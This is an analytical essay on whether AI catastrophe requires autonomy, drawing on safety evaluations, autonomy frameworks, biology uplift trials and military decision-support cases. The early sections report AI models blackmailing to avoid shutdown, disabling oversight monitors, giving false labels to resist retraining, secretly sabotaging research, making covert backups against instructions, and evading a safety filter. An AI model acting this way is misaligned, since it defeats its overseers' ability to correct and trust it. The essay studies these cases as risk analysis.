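Anthropic also had a Claude Mythos model examine its training tasks for any that reward seeking power or resources. This is a sensible precaution, but Mowshowitz notes that it depends on the tasks working as they appear to. A task that can't be completed honestly might reward rule-breaking even if its description looks harmless.

In the best-known test of 2025, reported in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal, and had not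 seen such behaviour in actual use. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it, so ambiguity again explained only part of the behaviour.

Instrumental reasoning is harder to separate from imitation here, because an affair, a secret and a deadline are common in thrillers, and a model trained on many thrillers might be completing a familiar plot. A useful test would keep the plot but change whether replacement threatens the task, for example by telling the model that its replacement will pursue the same goal. If the model still blackmailed at the same rate, that would be evidence against instrumental reasoning about the task.

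In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a related comparison on OpenAI's o1. When researchers told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs, in about 5 percent of tests it tried to disable the system monitoring it. Without that instruction, it did so in less than 1 percent. This is what we would expect from instrumental reasoning, since a weaker goal gives the model less reason to resist. But the model may also have taken the strongly worded order as a cue to play a certain kind of character.

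### What changed by the summer of 2026

Chin reports that in May 2026 Anthropic reduced blackmail in its test from 65 to 19 percent by training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. Newer Claude models score at or near zero. Stories changed how a model responded to a threat of shutdown, which is some evidence that text shaped the original response. It does not show that the blackmail came from stories, because new training can suppress a behaviour whatever its source.

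A score of zero also needs some caution, because some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising that it was in a test. Claude had blackmailed much more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, mention a later experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent.

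Lynch and colleagues used an AI auditor to search newer models for other failures in simulated workplaces, rather than repeating the shutdown tests. They found models secretly sabotaging research, helping to conceal fraud, giving false labels to other models' behaviour, and steering an employee towards leaking confidential information. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until something went wrong, so the failure rates can't be used to rank the models fairly.

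The study of false labels is the most useful here because it includes the kind of control the shutdown tests lacked. Researchers showed models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. They asked the models whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. In one condition, they added that answering "no" would help train such refusals out of future models. In another, they said that answering "yes" would do this.

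Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86 percent of calls in the first condition and 17 percent in the reversed one. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74 percent and 3 percent. Both conditions used the same records and question, so ambiguity in the question cannot explain the difference. The models changed their answers according to the consequences they expected, as instrumental reasoners would.

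The models protected a way of behaving rather than their own operation. This resembles the second item on Omohundro's list, the protection of goals from change. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the training as a change to future versions of itself, while other models simply objected to making AI less willing to refuse harmful requests. Ambiguity in the labels still made the behaviour easier. When researchers defined the labels more strictly, Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell from 86 to 7 percent, although it then gave no usable answer in 76 percent of calls, mostly because it refused.

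In the sabotage scenario, a research team planned to remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew consent to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the team's assistant, had already objected. It secretly undermined the work in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models did so in none of 200. Gemini was defending another model, so self-preservation does not explain its behavior. Its output in 12 of the 20 runs also mentioned that the situation might be a test, so it might behave differently in a real laboratory.

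One of the simulations did involve a shutdown. Gemini had been instructed to comply gracefully if the operator ended its work. When the operator asked it to finish up and write a farewell post, it published a backup of its memory instead, and when told to remove the backup, it secretly made another. Its instructions were clear, and the backups didn't help with its assigned tasks. Imitation is a plausible explanation, since the scenario cast Gemini as an independent online personality and drew on a real incident involving such an agent. Rerunning the scenario with a plain job description instead of the personality would test this explanation. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for the behaviour, so it may be rare.

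### When agents get in one another's way

Agents may also come into conflict when nobody threatens to shut them down. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each of six Claude models.

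All the models soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. They shut down rival processes, locked rivals out of the system and disguised their own activities. The researchers classified how each run ended: one side won by force, all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. About 60 percent of those two models' runs ended by force, according to the Business Insider figures in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*.

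The truces are less reassuring than the 98 percent figure makes them seem. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents locked their rivals out before making peace. In several others, they held a contest over which version of the program performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers then abandoned what their users had asked for. The agents settled the dispute peacefully, but without asking the people whose instructions conflicted.

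Instrumental reasoning explains why the agents fought, since at most one of the three could complete its task, but not why Mythos 5 usually made peace when it had the same incentive to keep fighting as the older models. Anthropic suspects that the difference is partly due to how well a model considers what other agents are trying to do. The instructions also contributed to the fighting, because they gave each agent a task but no guidance on what to do if another agent had a different one.

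Two changes to the test would help separate these causes. If the agents knew from the start that their orders conflicted and that a person would decide between them, any remaining sabotage could not be due to a misunderstanding. If each agent had its own copy of the program, it would gain nothing from harming the others. Sabotage that continued even then would suggest that the agents had learned, from human text or from training, to treat other agents as enemies.

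Anthropic has also described an unplanned conflict among some Mythos 5 agents that were supposed to solve mathematics problems separately. A fault sometimes placed them in the same working directory, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could use a service. Many of them ended the processes of the agents they shared with and tried to stop others from ending theirs. Anthropic had observed only one instance of this behavior.

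Of these cases, this one most resembles animals fighting over food, and it happened without a script designed to provoke it. Yet an agent whose process ended could not finish its problems, so trying to complete the task is enough to explain the result. Reward for removing obstacles would also explain it. To separate survival from the task, researchers could recreate the fault and tell each agent that its answers were safely stored and its work was complete. If an agent still tried to keep itself running, its behavior would be much harder to explain as an attempt to finish the task.

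Some of the agents also mistakenly thought a safety system was ending their processes because of words in their reasoning, and they changed their wording to avoid it. This is more worrying than the fight itself, because it means these agents were willing to evade what they took to be a safeguard to finish their mathematics work.

### How often this happens in ordinary work

Most of these tests put models in situations designed to produce bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. Monitoring everyday use provides better evidence. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses and were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent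 goal. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about several 2026 incidents in which its models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve the exercises, though in some cases they tried to stop.

URIBurner's summary of *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, by the evaluation group METR, likewise says that none of the participating companies observed long-term power-seeking goals in training or use. METR warned that monitoring had predictable gaps, so a model with information about them might escape notice.

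This evidence suggests that AI systems that resist control in ordinary work do so mainly to carry out a task someone gave them, which limits the danger only if the task has an end.

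## What autonomy means and whether catastrophe requires it

An AI agent can be called autonomous because it acts without approval or because it pursues goals that nobody gave it. An agent that gets round a safeguard to finish a task is autonomous only in the first sense if the task came from its user. The meaning of the claim that only an autonomous AI system could cause a catastrophe depends on which sense is used.

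### Three kinds of autonomy

*Operational autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving its steps. *Reproductive autonomy* is a system's ability to make and maintain copies of itself without human help. A system may also have *goals of its own*, meaning lasting aims that no developer or user gave it. A system with *full autonomy* has all three.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A computer worm keeps copying itself without its author's involvement, but it has no goals of its own. A trading program buys and sells too fast for anyone to approve each trade, but its owner gave it the goal of making a profit, and it doesn't copy itself. Real systems that have their own goals but none of the other properties are harder to find, though we can imagine a chatbot that nudges every user towards the same cause, whatever they ask about.

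| | Acts without approval | Copies itself | Has goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trading program | Yes | No | No |
| Imaginary chatbot with a cause | Hardly, since people decide what to do with its answers | No | Yes |
| Imaginary fully autonomous AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reproductive autonomy comes in degrees. A computer worm makes its own copies, but people supply the machines and the electricity. The agents that copied themselves in Palisade's tests depended on people in the same way. An AI system that needed no human help would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations.

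### A scale of operational autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role, and illustrate them with an agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
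|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work between them, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important step |
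| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or press an emergency off switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

The scale measures autonomy separately from ability. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if it has to wait for instructions, and an agent that can use only a calculator can be at level 5 if it runs all day unsupervised. A forecast that AI will become more capable therefore does not imply that it will become more autonomous.

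An agent's level is also, at best, a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so. If the user simply clicks "approve", the two are about equally risky. The "user" may also be another AI system. A company could have fifty level 1 agents that wait for orders from a supervising agent. Each would count as barely autonomous, even though no person was approving anything.

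Writers also disagree about what "fully autonomous" means. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses it for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control, and no such agent is yet in operation. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that can write and run their own code beyond the limits set for them. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), it means a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. None of these definitions requires a system to copy itself. Because the definitions differ, anyone reassured that full autonomy is far off should check which kind is meant.

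### No full autonomy, no catastrophe

The claim that catastrophe requires full autonomy rarely comes with an argument, but one can be constructed for it.

1. To cause a catastrophe, something must keep doing harm while people try to stop it.
2. The people who direct an AI system will not want a catastrophe, and will stop the system before it causes one.
3. So an AI system can contribute to a catastrophe only if it acts without approval, survives attempts to remove it and has a reason of its own to carry on.
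4. A system like that is fully autonomous.
5. So without full autonomy, AI cannot contribute to a catastrophe.

The first two premises do not always hold. Releasing a deadly virus or launching a missile takes one act, and it may be too late to stop it by the time anyone tries. Some people do want mass death, and others may not notice what their instructions are leading to.

The conclusion is that catastrophe requires full autonomy, so one credible route to catastrophe without full autonomy is enough to refute it. The route can be unlikely, as long as people and AI systems could really take each step.

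Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional and human-driven. In the route Chin describes, a malicious person uses a capable model to help make a weapon, releases the weapon and kills large numbers of people. The model only has to answer questions; it doesn't have to act alone, copy itself or have goals of its own. The probability of such an attack depends on how much the model's help adds to what the person could do without it.

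A machine can also contribute to catastrophe by being wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The computers had no goals and no power to launch anything, yet they could have contributed to a nuclear war if commanders had believed them. This counts against the claim that catastrophe requires autonomy. The case also supports the view that operational autonomy is dangerous, because it is good evidence for keeping people in charge of checking warnings and launching weapons.

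A defender could reply that in both cases people would be the real cause. The claim would then cover only catastrophes that AI brings about without human direction. By definition, such catastrophes require operational autonomy, but the claim would no longer imply that we are safe without it. It would also give no reason to think that reproductive autonomy or goals of the system's own are necessary.

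Autonomy may still make catastrophe much more probable. Let *F* stand for the existence of fully autonomous AI and *C* for a catastrophe to which AI contributes. Then

P(*C*) = P(*F*) × P(*C* given *F*) + P(not *F*) × P(*C* given not *F*)

The necessity claim sets the last factor to zero. Suppose instead, for illustration, that fully autonomous AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in some period, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent with such AI and 1 percent without it. The two parts of the sum are then 1 percent and 0.95 percent. Full autonomy makes a catastrophe twenty times as likely, yet nearly half the total risk comes from futures without it. If the chance of full autonomy were 50 percent, the parts would be 10 percent and 0.5 percent, and autonomy would deserve most of the attention. So people who agree about how dangerous autonomy is may still disagree about priorities,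 because they disagree about how soon it will come.

### Five dimensions that do not multiply

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine how a failure involving AI could grow into human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence. They use five dimensions to describe an AI system that acts more or less independently:

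- capability, or what the system can do
- autonomy, or how far it can choose and carry out actions with limited human intervention
- access, meaning the tools, permissions and people through which it can affect the world
- persistence, or how long its activity continues
- strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt

They write that these are "not a checklist". A system with little autonomy could help someone do harm, one brief action could have lasting consequences, and a disastrous error could happen without any plan to outwit people. Persistence does not require a wish to survive. A scheduled task can keep a process going, and so can an organisation that has come to depend on it, as in Hendrycks's payroll example.

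Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal rule that multiplies scores for each dimension. If each dimension were scored from 0 to 1 and the scores multiplied, a system with no autonomy would always have a risk of zero, whatever its capability and access. The rule would therefore assume that catastrophe requires autonomy. They treat misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate routes, distinct from an AI system going wrong by itself. If we add up the risks from separate routes, removing autonomy reduces some of them and may leave others unchanged. The total is only approximate because the routes can interact. For instance, competition may lead a company to weaken the safeguards that would have stopped a criminal.

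The analysis has no data on how much each dimension contributes and does not specify how they combine, so it gives no basis for estimating how much autonomy adds to the danger. Its most useful contribution is the requirement that every step towards extinction have its own evidence. Autonomy may matter more for extinction than for mass death. People live in many different places and conditions, so a disaster that killed hundreds of millions would still leave survivors. One person with a weapon could cause mass death, but finding and killing the survivors would probably take a long effort that adapted to their attempts to hide, which would make persistence and strategic competence much harder to do without.

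### Which kinds of autonomy an actual incident involved

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on assigned cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as a warning that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents had more operational autonomy than OpenAI had meant to give them. Feng and colleagues had suggested that level 5 agents might be acceptable in a closed environment, where their actions can't affect the outside world. OpenAI had intended its test environment to be closed. A scale that rates agents by their design will miss any autonomy they gain through their own actions.

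The agents had little reproductive autonomy, since they depended on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop the tests. It is less clear whether they had their own goals. Most of what they did served the tests, but OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. Nobody had given them that aim, but it grew out of their assigned work, and an aim that arises in one situation is weak evidence of one that lasts across situations. The agents were arguably fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, because they ran their own code beyond the limits set for them, but they were not autonomous by the definition used here.

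Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks the group kept to the unambitious goal of getting the answers to its tests. But in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, he warns that a goal that appears only in certain contexts can be dangerous, because many agents in the same context may go wrong together. A developer who argued that a model was safe because it had no lasting goals would overlook this danger.

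The incident undermines step 3 of the argument, which assumes that a system will defy people only if it has a reason of its own. Here the system defied people to carry out a task it had been assigned. The incident does not refute the necessity claim by itself, because it fell far short of a catastrophe.

### The case that autonomy matters most

Several writers think autonomy is the main danger, though not the only one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises as people give up more control. Their scale runs from a program that only displays a model's output to an agent that writes and runs new code. At every level below the top, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such a block in a way they never considered.

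They reached this conclusion by asking how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They reasoned from existing research and product claims, and did not measure how often harm occurs. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest it could help when the information is too complex for the user to follow, because human intervention can then make the result worse. That is a reason to let an agent finish an analysis alone, but a much weaker reason to let it act on the results.

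Adewumi and colleagues use a scale with three levels. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They fear that a level 3 system might replace the goal people gave it with one that is harmful to humanity. But they also write that level 2 lethal autonomous weapons, without responsible human oversight, would be enough to pose an existential threat, though they do not explain how such weapons would cause human extinction. Mitchell and colleagues also find serious risks at lower levels, so two of the strongest opponents of full autonomy cannot be cited in support of the claim that catastrophe requires it.

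Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, come closer to it. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals, and "affordances" (ways of acting on the world) to escape human control dangerously. Removing any one of these should prevent most such losses of control. This is a claim about what is necessary, but only for loss of control, and the list does not include the ability to copy oneself.

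Their proposed alternative, called Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and strictly limit the actions available to it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain what people have observed. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. An engineer who asked whether a bridge could carry a heavier load would get a probability and the reasons for it. The training would have a single correct solution, so in principle the system could not choose an answer to influence the engineer. Even an honest forecast can change what it predicts, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. The system could avoid this by working out what would happen if it had no influence.

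Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would only approximate the correct solution, though they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Their proposal is a research plan, so its safety depends on whether anyone can build the system as described.

They also want to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. The limit would have to be very strict for agents that take many actions. If the limit were a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, an agent that took 10,000 actions just below it would almost certainly cause a disaster, assuming the risks were independent. To keep the total risk of those actions to about 1 percent, the limit would have to be one in a million, and the estimates would have to be accurate at that level.

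### AI that maintains itself indefinitely

A more radical argument concerns an AI that maintains itself indefinitely without people. It would have to keep replacing worn-out hardware, and both the new parts and the code stored on them would vary. Variants that helped to maintain the machinery would persist and spread, so selection would act even on a single AI, because its components would form a population. To keep humans safe, the AI would have to predict and correct the effects of all these changes, which would multiply faster than any controller could track. Machines also need different conditions from humans and can survive a wider range of temperatures and pressures. On this view, the changes would make the earth uninhabitable for people within a few hundred years at most.

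Some variants would almost certainly have an advantage, but a variant with an advantage does not always spread. By the earlier calculation of copying against correction, a variant that leaves 1 percent more copies than its rivals stops spreading if the AI removes it from one copy in a hundred each round. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that correction would fall short of even that modest rate. Critics point out that the AI could store many identical copies of its most important code and compare them. Defenders reply that comparing copies reveals a file that has changed, but not one that was harmful from the start or becomes harmful in new circumstances. This difficulty is real and resembles the problem of habits that no test detects, but it does not show that undetected variants would spread faster than an AI constantly looking for them could remove them.

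The timescale has much less support. It rests partly on a trend in energy use that, if it continued, would produce enough waste heat to melt lead on the earth's surface in under 400 years. That heat would also destroy a civilisation that had no AI, so the calculation is better evidence that the trend will end than for the timescale. Nobody has calculated how fast selection among the components would work.

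Even if the whole argument succeeded in showing that full autonomy leads to catastrophe in the long run, it would leave open whether catastrophe could happen without full autonomy. The argument also has little bearing on a system that still needs people to repair it.

### Whether tools stay tools

Özkural (2014) argues in *Godseed* that the "simplest solution" to fears about harmful AI drives is to avoid autonomy. He says that a machine that only answers questions is passive, has no will and is not dangerous. He considers a case where a politician asks such a machine how to win an election and receives a plan that ends humanity, but dismisses the scenario as ridiculous science fiction.

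Özkural is right that the machine would not carry out the plan, but the politician might. In the same paper he writes that people are already using robots for war crimes and that we should worry about those who will use them for evil. So even he does not think AI without autonomy is harmless. His proposal is meant to remove the danger of a machine that acts against everyone's wishes.

It may not remove even that, because users can turn a tool into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could do this with their own Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A short program can carry out the answers and report the results. The model still only answers questions, but together with the program it pursues a goal in the world. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, autonomy is a property of how people deploy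 a system, so a developer cannot rule it out by building a model that only answers questions.

Competition gives people a reason to write such programs, just as Hendrycks expects it to make firms drop their checks. Suppose a job has 500 steps, and each step takes the system ten seconds to do and a person two minutes to check. Checking every step would lengthen the job from less than an hour and a half to about 18 hours. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for more autonomous systems.

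This pressure is strong, but it doesn't make full autonomy inevitable. If only ten of the 500 steps could do serious harm, a person could check those ten in 20 minutes, and the firm would lose very little. But identifying those ten is hard, and Feng and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems for level 4 agents. Another is that bored users may approve whatever the agent shows them.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent gained a new tool or moved to a new environment. This could restrain companies that need their customers' trust, but it would do little to stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights and can write the necessary program at home.

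## Catastrophe through the people who use AI systems

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can do harm by asking the model questions and acting on the answers, without turning it into an agent. A well-meaning person can also do harm by acting on a system's wrong recommendation. AI with almost no autonomy could therefore contribute to a catastrophe through misuse or mistaken reliance.

### From intent to mass harm

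Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, so a model's obedience does not protect against it. The main obstacles are the steps an attacker must complete. For a biological attack, somebody must want to cause mass death, learn how to do it, obtain the necessary materials and carry out the work successfully. The weapon must then harm large numbers of people despite vaccines, quarantine and other defences.

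AI most obviously helps with knowledge, because it can explain technical material to a beginner and answer follow-up questions. It can also help with execution by working out why something failed. It can help less with getting materials, because suppliers control them. It might even strengthen intent a little, if people who would have assumed an attack was beyond them came to think they might succeed.

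Better access to knowledge can substantially raise the risk of mass harm even if skills, materials and defences remain the bottleneck, contrary to a common objection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of those who seriously attempt an attack acquire the knowledge, 20 percent of those obtain the materials, 5 percent of those do the work successfully, and 20 percent of those cause mass harm. The chance that an attempt ends in mass harm is then one in 5,000. If AI raises the first figure to 40 percent and the other stages stay as hard as before, the chance quadruples to one in 1,250.

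A bottleneck therefore keeps the risk low, but the risk can still rise. The real increase would probably be smaller than this, because people who need AI to acquire the knowledge are likely to be worse at laboratory work than people who acquired it without AI. And if almost nobody can get through one of the stages, help with the others barely raises the risk.

### Trials of AI help with biology

Researchers call the improvement in what people can do when they have AI as well as the internet "uplift". *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on computer-based problems relevant to biological security. The participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds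 and could program, each worked under only one of those conditions.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, out of eight in total. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so more skilful users would presumably have gained more. Despite safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be useful for misuse.

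These results suggest that AI greatly strengthens the knowledge stage, but answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do that work. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

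The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but nine successes were too few to rule out a substantial effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The group with AI made somewhat better partial progress, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of growing living cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

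Some people took the result as confirmation that the real barrier is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task, which participants had to plan at a computer before doing it by hand. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 succeeded.

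The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been 12 out of 29 (41 percent) instead of 12 out of 56 (21 percent). The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who planned well were perhaps also more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models frequently gave wrong advice, so lack of practice cannot explain all the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

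Jia, Bostock and Mak also dispute how high the barrier is, arguing in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, the trial's long and difficult sequence provides little evidence about cruder attacks, although those might also kill fewer people.

Neither trial tested the other parts of the objection. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and no ethical experiment could test whether a weapon would get past a country's defences. The objection holds for a novice working alone for eight weeks with a 2025 chatbot, who would probably have failed. It is much weaker for a novice with a current model, or for a group that includes someone with laboratory training.

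### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack requires no laboratory and few physical materials, so a model that can write and run code can directly help carry one out. In Palisade's tests, Claude models improved rapidly at breaking into computers when people ordered them to. Those targets were easy, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had a real company as their target. A criminal could direct a model with the same skills one command at a time, approving each command.

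It is harder to see how a cyberattack would cause mass death. It would have to do something like cut off power or water across a large region until hospitals and food supplies failed, and neither of these cases came anywhere near that. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, but they then have to fix them, and an attacker may need only one that they missed. The evidence that AI helps people carry out attacks is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological ones, but it is less certain that a successful cyberattack would lead to a catastrophe.

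### Following a wrong recommendation

People can also do great harm with AI without intending to, for example through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A person may follow the system's wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no warning.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured how often people follow wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received an opinion that the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst. The opinion was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

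In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public switched to it about 18 percent of the time and cadets about 8 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The rates must be higher among people who started with the right answer, because the overall rates include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to it.

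Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people distrust AI more often than they trust it too much. This figure is probably misleading, because they analysed about as many trials as one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice. The 45 percent would then count people as rejecting the advice when they had answered correctly at the start and kept their answer after the AI agreed.

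The cadets' lower error rate suggests that training can reduce automation bias, although the groups also differed in other ways and the public took part three years earlier. Participants changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst, so the problem is not specific to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests were good, but it would also lead cadets to accept a rare failure that the tests had missed.

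A system that is usually right can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose one system makes 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and its wary users catch 90 of them. A more accurate system makes 20, but its users trust it and catch five. The more accurate system then leads to 15 mistakes, compared with 10 for the other.

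### The false alarm of 1983

Warnings of nuclear attack leave very little time to check them. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer system that analysed satellite data reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system was supposed to give the Soviet Union a few extra minutes to decide how to react (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). According to Chatham House, a British research institute, tension between the two countries was extremely high at the time.

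Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five, he doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. He was right, and an account in the AI Incident Database attributes the warning to a satellite that mistook sunlight reflected off cloud tops for missile launches.

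As with the American false alarm of 1980, the danger was that people would believe the machine's false warning. It is uncertain how close the warning Petrov received came to contributing to a nuclear war, because he did not control the missiles and his superiors might have doubted it too.

Petrov's doubts were reasonable even if the system was very reliable. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was one in 10,000, and the system would detect every real attack but gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 10,000 nights, it would give about one true alarm and ten false ones. The system would be right 99.9 percent of the time, but an alarm would be about ten times as likely to be false as true.

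People should not always trust their instincts over a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Besides instinct, Petrov had a second source of evidence, the radar, and a clear idea of what a real attack would look like.

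### Military decision support in 2026

The United States now uses AI on a very large scale to help choose targets. Its main tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude is part of the system. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven became a formal, long-term Pentagon programme in March 2026 and supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

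AI has made targeting much faster. Before that war, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Speed can also save lives. The same analysis cites an American general who said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

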